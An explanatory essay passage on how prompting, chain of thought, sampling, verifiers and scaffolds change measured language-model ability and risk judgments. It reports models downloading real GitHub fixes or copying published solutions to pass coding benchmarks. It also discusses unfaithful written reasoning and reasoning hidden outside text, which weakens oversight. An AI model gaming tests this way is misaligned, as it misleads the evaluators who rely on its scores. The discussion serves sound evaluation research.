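Both theorems are about what a transformer could compute with suitable weights, which training may never produce. They also concern inputs of unlimited length. A four-step school maths problem should fit comfortably into GPT-3's 96 layers, so the theorems can't fully explain why the model got so many such problems wrong.

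Training data probably also explains part of the difference. Gwern speculates that people rarely write out their working in full, so a model that imitates their text will usually try to give the answer at once. That would explain why GPT-3 had to be prompted to work in steps. Writing out the steps may also help because each one is a small problem of a kind that appears often in the training data, such as 23 - 20.

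Gwern offers a toy model of how much this matters. Suppose a problem has n steps, each step succeeds with probability P, and one mistake ruins the answer. The chance of a correct answer is then Pⁿ. With five steps, raising P from 90% to 99% raises that chance from about 59% to about 95%. Gwern estimates that it might take a model more than ten times larger to get the same improvement without written steps.

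The same calculation suggests why small models gained little. If a model gets each step right half the time, it will solve a five-step problem about 3% of the time. Raising its success on each step to 60% brings that to only 8%. Many small models did worse when they wrote out their steps, which the calculation doesn't explain. Wei and colleagues found that these models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning, and often repeated themselves or never reached an answer that the grader could read. Larger models made fewer basic errors. When asked how many 6-inch pieces can be cut from a 4-foot wire, the 62-billion-weight PaLM model multiplied 4 by 6. The 540-billion-weight model converted the feet to inches and then divided.

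The toy model doesn't account for a language model noticing a mistake and going back to fix it. It also assumes that the language model has already found the right steps, but when GPT-3 summed a list, a human found them.

### Models that do it unasked

In 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first of what developers now call reasoning models. Developers train these models to write a chain of thought before answering, even when the user doesn't ask for one. They typically use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. Maths and programming suit this method because software can often check the result. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports that such models later won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that one from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry, in May 2026.

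Telling a model like this to think step by step should add little, since it already does so. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) tested this on a chemistry model at three stages of its training. The researchers gave the model 5,000 reactions, sampled eight answers to each, and compared prompts that told it to think more, to consider alternatives or to commit to an answer. None improved accuracy at any stage. Telling the model to think more lowered accuracy by 0.90 percentage points from 29.0% at one stage, by 0.26 from 38.8% at the next, and by 0.42 from 41.3% at the last. Only the 0.90-point loss was clearly more than chance.

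Even that loss came largely from answers that the grading software couldn't read. Among the readable answers, the prompt to think more was associated with a gain of 1.15 points. This is one specialised model, so the exact figures may not carry over to others. But it makes sense that an instruction that more than quadrupled GPT-3's score on MultiArith in 2022 would do much less for a model trained to reason.

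The models that Calderon and colleagues tested recalled many more facts when they could reason first, so a tester can still underestimate a model by cutting its reasoning short.

### Are the written steps the real ones?

A model's written reasoning does not always produce its answer, even when both are correct. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) tested a small reasoning model, Qwen3-1.7B, by estimating after each written step how well the model would do if it continued from there. A step counted as consequential if it changed this estimate by at least 0.1 and the change lasted. Responses usually contained at least one consequential step.

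The researchers then added a hint to the question, such as a remark that an expert thinks the answer is B. The model still wrote out its reasoning, but most responses had no consequential step. In one example, the estimate stayed close to its maximum throughout. The hint had apparently determined the answer before the model wrote anything, and even a step that mentioned the hint might make no difference.

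Quanta Magazine describes several related findings. In a 2025 study of large open reasoning models, 30% to 60% of the steps had minimal effect on the answers to maths questions, and removing half of them barely hurt performance. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant text and found that it did just as well on a formal reasoning task. A 2024 study from New York University found that strings of dots could replace readable reasoning. The New York models had been trained to use the dots, while LaMDA had only seen them in a prompt, which may explain the apparent contradiction between the two results.

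Kambhampati suspects that a chain of thought works like muttering to yourself to jog your memory, where the exact words hardly matter as long as they bring up something useful. This idea fits the recovered facts in Calderon and colleagues' test better than the explanation about layers, because recalling which band first played at a club isn't a long calculation. It fits long arithmetic less well, since the model has to carry the right digit. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismisses much of the critical research, and attributes one well-known negative result from Apple to a quirk in how now-obsolete models were trained. The critics accept that findings about small open models may not apply to the best commercial ones.

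The 30–60% figure is also less damning than it sounds. The other 40–70% of steps have more than a minimal effect, and even a step that doesn't change the answer can be part of real reasoning. For example, deleting the line where somebody double-checks a correct sum doesn't change the sum.

When measuring ability, whether the model's answer is right matters more than whether its written steps accurately describe how it got there. But testers also read those steps to find out why a model failed, as Wei and colleagues did with LaMDA, and this diagnosis is reliable only to the extent that the steps match the model's actual computation.

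In some newer designs, the extra steps needn't appear as text. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that looped transformers, which run their layers repeatedly before writing anything, can perform any deterministic calculation that a chain of thought can, in the same number of rounds. In September 2026, a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) described plans for OpenAI's Astra model to use "recurrent depth", a technique for reasoning outside the usual written sequence. If such a model answers immediately, a tester can't infer that it solved the problem in a single pass.

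## How does the way answers are sampled change measured ability?

If the software picks tokens at random, a second run on the same problem may produce a different chain of thought and a different answer. A tester therefore has to choose a decoding rule and a number of attempts, and these choices can change a score as much as the prompt can.

### Picking the next token

Greedy decoding usually doesn't produce a model's best work when the text is long. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, continue the openings of web documents for up to 200 tokens. With greedy decoding, 73.66% of the continuations ended in a loop, repeating a phrase at least three times, compared with 0.28% of human-written texts. Each repetition made the next one more probable, so loops were hard to leave.

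Sampling from the full probabilities removed the loops, but the text was often incoherent. For example, one news story about stranded whales included a migration of "umidauda". Holtzman and colleagues blame the tens of thousands of tokens that are each unlikely but together have a significant probability. If that combined probability is 1% at each step, a text of 200 tokens has about an 87% chance of containing at least one of them.

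Lowering the temperature makes such tokens rarer but brings back some of the repetition. Nucleus sampling, the alternative that Holtzman and colleagues proposed, removes them altogether by sampling only from the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. If p is 0.9 and four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, the top two add up to only 0.8, so the third stays in and the fourth drops out. Dividing the remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.95, gives about 0.53, 0.32 and 0.16. With p at 0.95, GPT-2 ended in a loop 0.36% of the time, close to the human rate. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) later gave a theoretical reason why this works, proving that cutting off tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token could really occur at that point.

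The best temperature also depends on how many attempts the model gets. Take a set of sums on which the model's scores are always 2 for one answer and 1 for another, as with 47 and 57 earlier. Suppose the right answer has the higher score on 60% of the sums and the lower score on the rest:

| Temperature | Right with one attempt | Right at least once in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 63% |
| 1 | 55% | 98% |

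At a low temperature, the model nearly always gives its top-scoring answer. This gives the best chance of success on a single attempt, but if the model has ten attempts, the other nine mostly repeat the first. For a version of Codex with 679 million weights, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for one sample and 0.8 was best for a hundred.

Random guessing would beat the 98% in the table, because with only two possible answers, ten guesses include the right one about 99.9% of the time. Counting a question as solved when any of many attempts succeeds tells us about ability only if a lucky guess is very unlikely, as it is when the task is to write a computer program.

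### A hundred programs per problem

Chen and colleagues counted successes this way on HumanEval, their 164 programming problems. The measure is called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. They also fine-tuned Codex further on correct standalone functions, taken from programming contests and open-source projects, and called the result Codex-S. Both models in this table have 12 billion weights:

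| Model | How the answer counts | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | One sample | 28.8 |
| Codex | Any of 100 samples passes the tests | 70.2 |
| Codex-S | One sample | 37.7 |
| Codex-S | The likeliest of 100 samples passes | 44.5 |
| Codex-S | Any of 100 samples passes the tests | 77.5 |

(Chen and colleagues also give 72.3% for Codex with 100 samples, without explaining the difference.) Taking one sample per problem would have suggested that Codex couldn't solve most of HumanEval, but with 100 samples it wrote a working program for about 70% of the problems. A version of Codex with 300 million weights, one-fortieth the size of the full model, solved 36.3% with 100 samples, more than the full model solved with one.

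To estimate pass@k, Chen and colleagues drew n = 200 samples for each problem and counted the number that passed, c. They then averaged this over the problems:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n, so the fraction is the share of k-sample groups that contain no correct sample.

A simpler formula, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, gives results that are too low on average. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, so its true pass@2 is 75%, and a tester draws two samples. Neither is correct a quarter of the time, one is correct half the time, and both are correct a quarter of the time. The simpler formula gives 0%, 75% and 100% in these cases, for an average of 62.5%. This is too low because the formula treats the two attempts as draws with replacement, so it can count the same failure twice. The formula of Chen and colleagues gives 0%, 100% and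 100%, for the correct average of 75%.

Codex got the scrambled-letters function right one time in 200, so a single-sample test would nearly always record it as beyond the model. If the true success rate is known to be one in 200, the chance of at least one success in 100 samples is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%. If a tester has only seen one success in 200 samples, the unbiased formula gives 50%, because half of all possible groups of 100 contain the successful sample. With so few successes, either estimate could easily be far off.

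### Turning many answers into one

A programmer who uses Codex wants one program, and may not have any tests to pick it with. The simplest substitute is to take the sample to which the model gave the highest average probability per token. Codex-S reached 44.5% this way, which closes only about a sixth of the gap between taking one sample and choosing by unit tests. Ranking by the program's total probability was sometimes slightly worse than picking at random, probably because every extra token lowers the total, so the ranking favours short programs.

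Voting works better when answers are short enough to compare. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 chains of thought for each question and took the most common final answer. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, this raised the score of Google's largest PaLM model from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%.

In one problem, Henry makes a 60-mile bike trip, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far apart the stops are. With greedy decoding, PaLM subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled solutions reached the correct answer, 25. One subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, and the other worked out that the second stop came at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Wang and colleagues suggest that correct solutions tend to reach the same answer even when they use different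 reasoning, while mistakes lead to different answers.

Voting over different prompts helped much less than voting over sampled solutions. When Wang and colleagues put the prompt's solved examples into 40 different orders and used greedy decoding for each, voting raised LaMDA's score on GSM8K only from 17.1% to 19.2%. Voting over 40 sampled solutions raised it to 27.7%. Voting can also make written reasoning helpful on tasks where a single chain of reasoning lowers accuracy. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM scored 85.8% without written reasoning, 81.0% with one chain of reasoning, and 88.4% with voting over many chains. Most of the benefit of voting usually came from the first 5 or 10 samples.

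Another option is to train a second model to recognise correct answers. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on GSM8K and had it write 100 solutions to each training problem. They marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer and trained a verifier to predict the marks. On new problems, the verifier scored 100 solutions and the system returned the highest-scoring one. The verifier improved accuracy about as much as making the model 30 times larger. PaLM narrowly beat this system's 55% in 2022.

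With 6-billion-parameter models, though, accuracy rose up to 400 sampled solutions per problem and then fell. Cobbe and colleagues think a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly.

They also found that as fine-tuning went on, the score with one guess kept rising, but the score with 100 guesses peaked after the first few passes through the data and then dropped sharply. The model had become overconfident, and its guesses were too alike. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) warns that the two scores can also move in opposite directions during reinforcement learning.

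### A million attempts

Programming contest problems come with a few example tests, which make it much easier to select among sampled answers. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes a DeepMind system that wrote up to a million programs per problem. To vary them, it wrote half in Python and half in C++, and put random topic tags and difficulty ratings in the prompts. It then discarded the programs that failed the example tests, about 99% of the total.

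That could still leave thousands of programs, and AlphaCode could submit only ten. So another model generated new test inputs, and the system grouped programs that gave the same outputs. It then submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest. This is a kind of vote, in which programs count as agreeing if their outputs match.

AlphaCode solved 21.0% of the problems its developers used for tuning when it drew 1,000 samples, 26.2% with 10,000, 31.8% with 100,000 and 34.2% with a million. Each gain of a few points took ten times as many samples, and Li and colleagues say that the costs "quickly become prohibitive". For about 10% of problems, the system never found a program that passed even the example tests.

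Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured the same effect on more tasks in *Large Language Monkeys*. Their measure, coverage, is the share of problems with at least one correct sample. On SWE-bench Lite, which tests models on fixing real problems in software projects, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt.

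Coverage grows slowly with more attempts because problems differ so much in difficulty. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, solves problems from the competition maths benchmark MATH 27% of the time on average. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) calculates from the model's actual success rates that ten attempts give a coverage of 61%, compared with about 96% (1 − 0.73^10) if every problem were equally hard. Coverage is lower because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems tested. Ten more attempts would rarely solve one of those 44, and would add nothing on problems it has already solved.

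Some of the largest increases in coverage may be mostly luck. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, went from 0.27% on MATH with one sample to 57% with 10,000. Many answers to maths problems are short numbers, and a program that picked random whole numbers up to 1,000 would almost certainly hit any given one within 10,000 tries. On programming contest problems, where a lucky guess is practically impossible, none of the Pythia models solved anything in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues checked 105 chains of thought behind correct answers to GSM8K problems and found over 90% of them sound, but those came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The 57% therefore isn't good evidence that Pythia can do competition maths.

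### Where selection stalls

On MATH, increasing the number of samples from 100 to 10,000 raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct sample) from 82.9% to 98.4%. Brown and colleagues also tried to pick one answer by voting, by using a reward model (a model trained to score answers), and by combining the two. The best result rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

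Bay and Yearick (2026) point out in *When More Sampling Hurts* that with enough samples, a vote always returns the model's most common answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer 20% of the time, one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, and various other answers the rest of the time. Twenty samples will include the right answer about 99% of the time, but the wrong answer becomes more likely to win the vote as the number of samples grows.

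Bay and Yearick measured this on 500 MATH problems, drawing 256 samples for each from a Llama model with 1 billion weights. Coverage reached 88%, while voting levelled off at about 45% by 64 samples. The model got only 20% of the problems right more than half the time, but on many of the others its mistakes were scattered, so the right answer could win with a minority of the votes.

A verifier has a different limit, which depends on how often it accepts wrong answers. Iyengar works it out for a system that picks at random among the answers its verifier accepts. If the model is right with probability p, and the verifier accepts right answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability f, then even with unlimited samples the system succeeds with probability

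tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

Suppose the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If the model is right 10% of the time, the limit is 50%. If the model is right only once in 200 tries, as with the scrambled letters, the limit is about 4%. Nearly everything the verifier accepts is then wrong, because the model produces so many more wrong answers than right ones. The verifier therefore has to be more accurate when right answers are rarer.

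Asking several verifiers helps less than it should, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers on a set of maths problems were each accepted by at least six of eight language models acting as judges. Software tests aren't perfect either. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that could give different results for the same program. In a set of 122 contest problems, tests rejected supposedly correct solutions to 35.

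Other recent work has found the same gap. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports that going from 8 to 16 samples on a set of hard geometry problems raised coverage from 60.3% to 68.9%, while a trained selector stayed at about 38%. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) argues that reliable selection needs information from outside the samples, such as running the code or checking a proof. Most of these measurements come from small open models, so the gap may be narrower for the best current ones. But its causes are not specific to small models, since a large model's most common answer can also be wrong.

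A user with no way to check answers would therefore have gotten correct answers to about 41% of these MATH problems from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model's 98% coverage meets Gwern's standard but not Marcus and Davis's.

### When does one success in 200 matter?

A model that succeeds once in 200 attempts could be good enough for somebody trying to do harm. It depends on whether each attempt takes little time and money, whether a success is easy to recognise, and whether failures have consequences.

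Attempts are often very cheap. In 2024, one attempt at a SWE-bench Lite problem with DeepSeek's model cost $0.0072, so 200 would have cost $1.44. Five attempts per problem with that model solved 29.6% of the problems, compared with 24.0% for one attempt with GPT-4o and 26.7% for one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The five attempts together cost less than a third as much as one attempt with either of the other models.

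Finding a way to break into a program can meet all three conditions. An attacker can run each suggested attack on a private copy of the program, see at once whether it works, and discard the failures without anyone noticing. A safety test that takes one sample per task would badly underestimate what this attacker could get from the model. The relevant figure is coverage at the number of attempts the attacker can make.

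For some dangers, a model's accuracy on one or a few attempts is a better guide than coverage. Somebody following a model's instructions for making a toxic chemical may spend weeks and a lot of money on each attempt, and a failed one may injure them. They may also be unable to tell a good set of instructions from 199 bad ones. Somebody breaking into a live network can easily tell when they have succeeded, but a failed attempt may alert the defenders.

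Where coverage is the right measure, the attacker may be able to make many more attempts than the tester did, so the tester has to extrapolate. Brown and colleagues found that a simple curve described the growth of coverage fairly well on most of their tasks, but fitted poorly for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on formal proofs. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that success rates on hard problems can be extremely small, which makes the uncertainty in such estimates important. If a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who draws 100 samples will see no successes about 99% of the time.

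## How much do tools and surrounding software add?

AlphaCode needed a lot of software around its model, but that software never gave the model the results of running its programs. When software does feed results back, a model can look things up, run calculations and detect its own mistakes. Software that gives a model tools, memory or repeated calls is called a scaffold, or a harness in many recent papers.

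### One task through the loop

Suppose a user asks a model to fix a program that crashes when it opens an empty file. The scaffold sends the model the request, along with instructions for using a command line. Then it might go like this:

1. The model writes a command that searches the project for code that opens files, and stops.
2. The scaffold runs the command and adds the result, a list of three files, to the end of the text.
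3. The model receives the longer text and writes a command to display one of the files.
4. The scaffold adds the file's contents. The model writes a command that changes a line and runs the tests.
5. One test fails. The scaffold adds the error message, and the model corrects its change.
6. The tests pass, and the model writes a phrase that tells the scaffold to stop.

At each step the model still only continues a text, but the text now contains facts about the project that were in neither the weights nor the user's request. Whoever writes the scaffold decides which tools the model gets, how much of a long result it sees, what to delete when the text gets too long, and when to give up. Any of these choices can change a score, just as the wording of a prompt can.

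### Search results and household chores

Some early systems changed only the prompt. The system in *Internet-augmented language models through few-shot prompting for open-domain question answering* (Lazaridou, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2022) didn't use a loop. It sent each question to Google word for word, cut the resulting pages into short passages, and put one passage at a time into the prompt of Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion weights. Gopher wrote four answers for each of 50 passages, and the system returned the answer that Gopher gave the highest probability.

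On Natural Questions, this scored 32.7%, compared with 25.8% when Gopher wrote 200 answers without any passages. A better rule for choosing among the answers raised the score to 38.4%. With a single answer per question, search added very little (23.1% against 21.7%), so most of the gain depended on having many answers to choose from. A Gopher model with 7 billion weights and search beat the 280-billion-weight model without it. (Researchers also express gains like this as the extra training compute that would bring the same improvement.)

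*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) prompted Google's largest PaLM model with solved examples that repeated a loop of written thought, action and result. The model continued the pattern with no change to its weights. In ALFWorld, a text game about doing chores in a simulated house, it completed 71% of the games with the best of six such prompts and 45% with the best prompt that had the thoughts removed. Its scores with the six thought prompts ranged from 48% to 71%, so the choice of examples mattered almost as much as the thoughts did.

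Tools can also lower a score. On HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from several Wikipedia articles, PaLM scored 27.4% when it could search Wikipedia this way and 29.4% with an ordinary chain of thought and no search. In a sample of wrong answers that Yao and colleagues read, invented facts accounted for 56% of the failures without search and none with it. With search, however, the model more often reasoned badly or got stuck repeating itself, and 23% of its failures came from searches that found nothing useful. A system that could switch between the two methods scored 35.1%.

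*ReAct* attributes its gains to combining reasoning and acting, but *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) argues that on tasks like ALFWorld the gains came from examples that closely resembled the test problem. If so, PaLM could still do ALFWorld's household tasks, but the design of the loop contributed less to its success than *ReAct* claims.

### Letting Python do the sums

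A tool's contribution is easiest to see when the tool does only one part of the job. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) had a version of Codex answer maths problems by writing programs, which a Python interpreter then ran. Again, they changed only the prompt. One of the solved examples in the prompt is about Olivia, who has $23 and buys five bagels for $3 each. The first three lines of its program store the numbers 23, 5 and 3 under descriptive names such as "bagel_cost". The next line multiplies the number of bagels by the price, and the last subtracts the result from Olivia's money.

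The interpreter gets 8. If Olivia had $4,127,863, the program would need one different number and Python would be just as accurate, whereas a model doing the subtraction itself might slip. To test this, Gao and colleagues made GSM-Hard, a copy of GSM8K in which a random number of up to seven digits replaces one of the numbers in each problem. These are the percentages that Codex solved:

| Method | GSM8K | GSM-Hard |
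|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 19.7 | 5.0 |
| Chain of thought | 65.6 | 23.1 |
| Program run by Python | 72.0 | 61.2 |

Gao and colleagues also compared 25 of the chains of thought with those for the same problems with small numbers. In 16 cases the reasoning was nearly identical, so Codex had apparently set up the right calculation but made an arithmetic error. Writing code helped little by itself. Codex scored 23.2% on GSM8K when it had to both write the program and work out its output.

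Python can't help if the model sets up the problem wrongly. The paper's example of a failed chain of thought shows this, perhaps unintentionally. A bakery bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and gets 6 back from a grocery store. The model calculated 200 − 132 − 6 = 62. The arithmetic is correct, but the model should have added the returned loaves, which gives 74. A program with the same mistake would also have given 62.

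Most of the 28% of GSM8K problems that Codex still got wrong with Python were presumably of this kind, since the interpreter doesn't make arithmetic mistakes. The score was also about 11 points lower on GSM-Hard, which replaces a number in each problem with a large random one, even though large numbers are no harder for Python. Perhaps some of the problems no longer made sense with the new numbers.

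The Python interpreter didn't remove prompt sensitivity. In one test, replacing names like "bagel_cost" with single letters in the prompt's solved examples lowered the score from 71.8% to 59.0%, even though the names don't affect how the code runs. The model text-davinci-001, which was worse at writing code, did better with an ordinary chain of thought than with the interpreter.

### Systems that also trained the model

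In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser. At each step the model received the question, part of the current page and a summary of its previous actions, and output a command to search, follow a link, scroll or quote a passage. When it had enough quotations, it wrote an answer based on them.

Nakano and colleagues believed GPT-3 couldn't use the browser without training, because it wouldn't know the commands. They fine-tuned it on about 6,000 examples of people using the browser, and trained a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers. The best version wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one the reward model scored highest. Judges preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the most popular answers on Reddit 69% of the time.

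These results combine the effects of the training, the browser and the 64 attempts, so they don't show how much the browser added. The extra attempts helped, since people preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer 68% of the time. *ReAct* later got PaLM to use a simpler set of search commands with six solved examples and no further training, so Nakano and colleagues may have been too pessimistic about what a prompt could do.

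*MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022) describes a system from the company AI21 Labs that sends each request to a suitable module, such as a calculator or a database. For arithmetic, the researchers kept the weights of a 7-billion-weight model fixed and trained ten artificial tokens placed at the start of the prompt. After training on 40 single-digit sums, the system got every test addition right, with numbers of up to nine digits. GPT-3 without a calculator had answered about a quarter of four-digit additions correctly.

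As with Python, every remaining mistake came from what the model passed to the calculator. A version trained on sums written in digits got 15.6% right when the numbers were written as words. Another version, trained on problems with one operation, got about 1% right when it had to add a number to the product of two others.

### The same model in different scaffolds

Developers now train their models to use tools, and companies compete to sell scaffolds for them. Some of the reported differences between scaffolds are large. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching scaffolds changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for the open model Kimi K2 Thinking. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of a harder set, SWE-bench Pro, in a standard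 scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own product.

METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, expected sceptics to say that its simple scaffolds were holding models back. Its *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared those scaffolds with the two commercial products. (This Codex is OpenAI's coding tool, not the 2021 model of the same name.) The measure was the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon in Claude Code than in METR's scaffold in 50.7% of resamples of the results, so neither had a clear advantage. GPT-5 had a longer time horizon in Codex in only 14.5% of resamples. In Codex, GPT-5 sometimes ended by offering further help to a user who didn't exist, probably because people normally use Codex interactively.

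Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, point out that most comparisons lack a basic control. Ten runs of one unchanged model and scaffold on SWE-bench Verified can differ by up to 6 points, so a gain of a few points from a new scaffold may be luck. They ran seven models in three scaffolds and repeated many of the runs. One of the scaffolds, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model nothing but a command line. Claude Code and OpenCode add special tools for files, long instructions and automatic shortening of the conversation. Four of the models also attempted a large set of mostly easier problems, with these percentages solved in the first run:

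| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.1 | 95.1 | 93.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.7 | 82.7 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.3 | 78.2 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 71.5 | 69.7 | 66.6 |

Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points. The main exception is Qwen3.8-27B, which did 8 to 9 points worse in OpenCode. Its replies sometimes hit a length limit, and OpenCode didn't continue them. Yet on the 45 hardest problems, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did 14 points better in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent over two runs. So testers can't assume that the best scaffold for one model is the best for every model.

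Scaffolds make more difference when a resource, such as context, is limited. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, limited a model to about 20,000 tokens of text at a time. Shortening old tool results and stepping in when the model got stuck raised the number of problems it solved from 43 to 72 out of 169, with the same weights. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o's score on customer service tasks fell from 0.667 to 0.400 when only the scaffold changed, a difference of only four tasks out of 15. A ReAct-style scaffold was the worst of the four scaffolds for all three models tested.

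A scaffold can also raise a score by letting the model cheat. When Liu and Han first ran the DeepSeek and Qwen models with web access, the models downloaded the real fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts, so the researchers discarded those runs and cut off the web. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found that one frontier model had copied published solutions on 351 of the problems it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of them. Some of the larger differences in earlier comparisons may therefore reflect which scaffolds gave models access to the answers.

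The choice of scaffold often affects cost more than accuracy. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found that scaffolds differed by 0 to 8 percentage points in the share of tasks solved, but by up to fortyfold in tokens used per solved task. This matters for risk because someone with a fixed budget can make many more attempts with a cheaper scaffold.

All of these scaffolds let the model run commands and see the results. None of the comparisons includes a model that has to fix a large project without doing either, so the small differences in accuracy don't show that scaffolds add little. The results suggest that, for recent models on these tasks, a very simple loop provides most of the benefit, though an elaborate one may still matter on longer or less familiar work.

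### Ten thousand agents or one prompt

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The proof, which a computer has checked, shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents, each a model running in a loop like the one above, found the solution in 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, that is about 100 years of work for a single agent.

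A month later OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model was given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. So it solved or made progress on about 9% of them with hardly any help from the person asking.

Comparing the two results doesn't show how much a huge system adds to a model, because the problems were different, the models may have been too, and a single prompt can set off a long period of reasoning and tool use. Measuring what the 10,000 agents added would require giving the same model the same problem with one agent, and ideally also with one agent given as much total computing time as the 10,000 had. The origin of the method is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took it up after hearing about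 Buckmaster's unpublished work, while OpenAI denies having seen that work.

Still, a model's failure when tested with one prompt would be poor evidence about what thousands of agents could do, even though the run on 4,000 problems shows that one prompt can bring out a great deal of capability.

### Whose ability is it?

Harding and Sharadin's narrow definition counts only the function from tokens to scores as the model. On that view, Codex could often turn a story problem from GSM-Hard into a correct program, and Python did the arithmetic. This division of credit seems fair, and it explains why the interpreter didn't help a model that was bad at writing programs.

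Gopher's training data ended in November 2020, and giving it a search engine raised its score on 80 questions about later facts from 15.8% to 22.4%. The search engine must have supplied any new facts. By contrast, the scaffold that Lewis tested mostly removed old text and interrupted repetition, which is much closer to writing a better prompt.

Lewis recommends testing the model and scaffold together as a single system. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends testing each model in several scaffolds and not crediting a model with an advantage that appears in only one. Lewis's approach suits a programmer choosing a product, who needs to know how well the whole product works. Testing in several scaffolds is better for a researcher comparing two models, who needs to keep the scaffold from determining the result.

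When judging risk, it hardly matters how much of a capability comes from the model and how much from its tools. If a model with a command line can break into a server, the harm to the server's owner is the same either way. The relevant comparison is with what the attacker could have done using the same tools without the model. A model that can work out what to calculate might add danger, even though a calculator by itself adds none because everybody already has one.

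Developers can limit the tools in their own products, and the early researchers relied on such limits. WebGPT could search and follow links but couldn't fill in forms, so it couldn't edit Wikipedia to create a convincing source for its answer. Those limits were in the scaffold, not the model, so anyone who can send text to a model and run software on their own computer can build a scaffold without them. Gao, Lazaridou, Yao and their colleagues only needed to send text to the model, without further access to its weights. A company can still monitor or refuse requests when the model runs on its own servers, but not when other people run published weights themselves.

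A risk judgment can therefore go out of date even if the model doesn't change. METR judged OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk improvement on its predecessors, partly because METR found no risk-critical change in "affordances", roughly what a model has the means to do. If users later gave that model much better tools, someone would have to recheck that part of the judgment.

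## Does better elicitation reveal an ability or supply it?

Gwern's argument that one success proves a model has the knowledge or skill being tested holds only if the success is too good to be luck and the prompt did not supply the answer. If the claim is about a skill rather than a fact, the model must also have worked out the answer instead of remembering it. The more prompts, samples and training a tester uses, the harder it is to be sure that these conditions are met.

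### Lucky prompts

With 20 independent tries at a four-option question, a random guesser is right at least once 99.7% of the time (1 − 0.75^20). So if someone tries 20 prompts on a single such question and one works, that is almost no evidence that the model has the ability.

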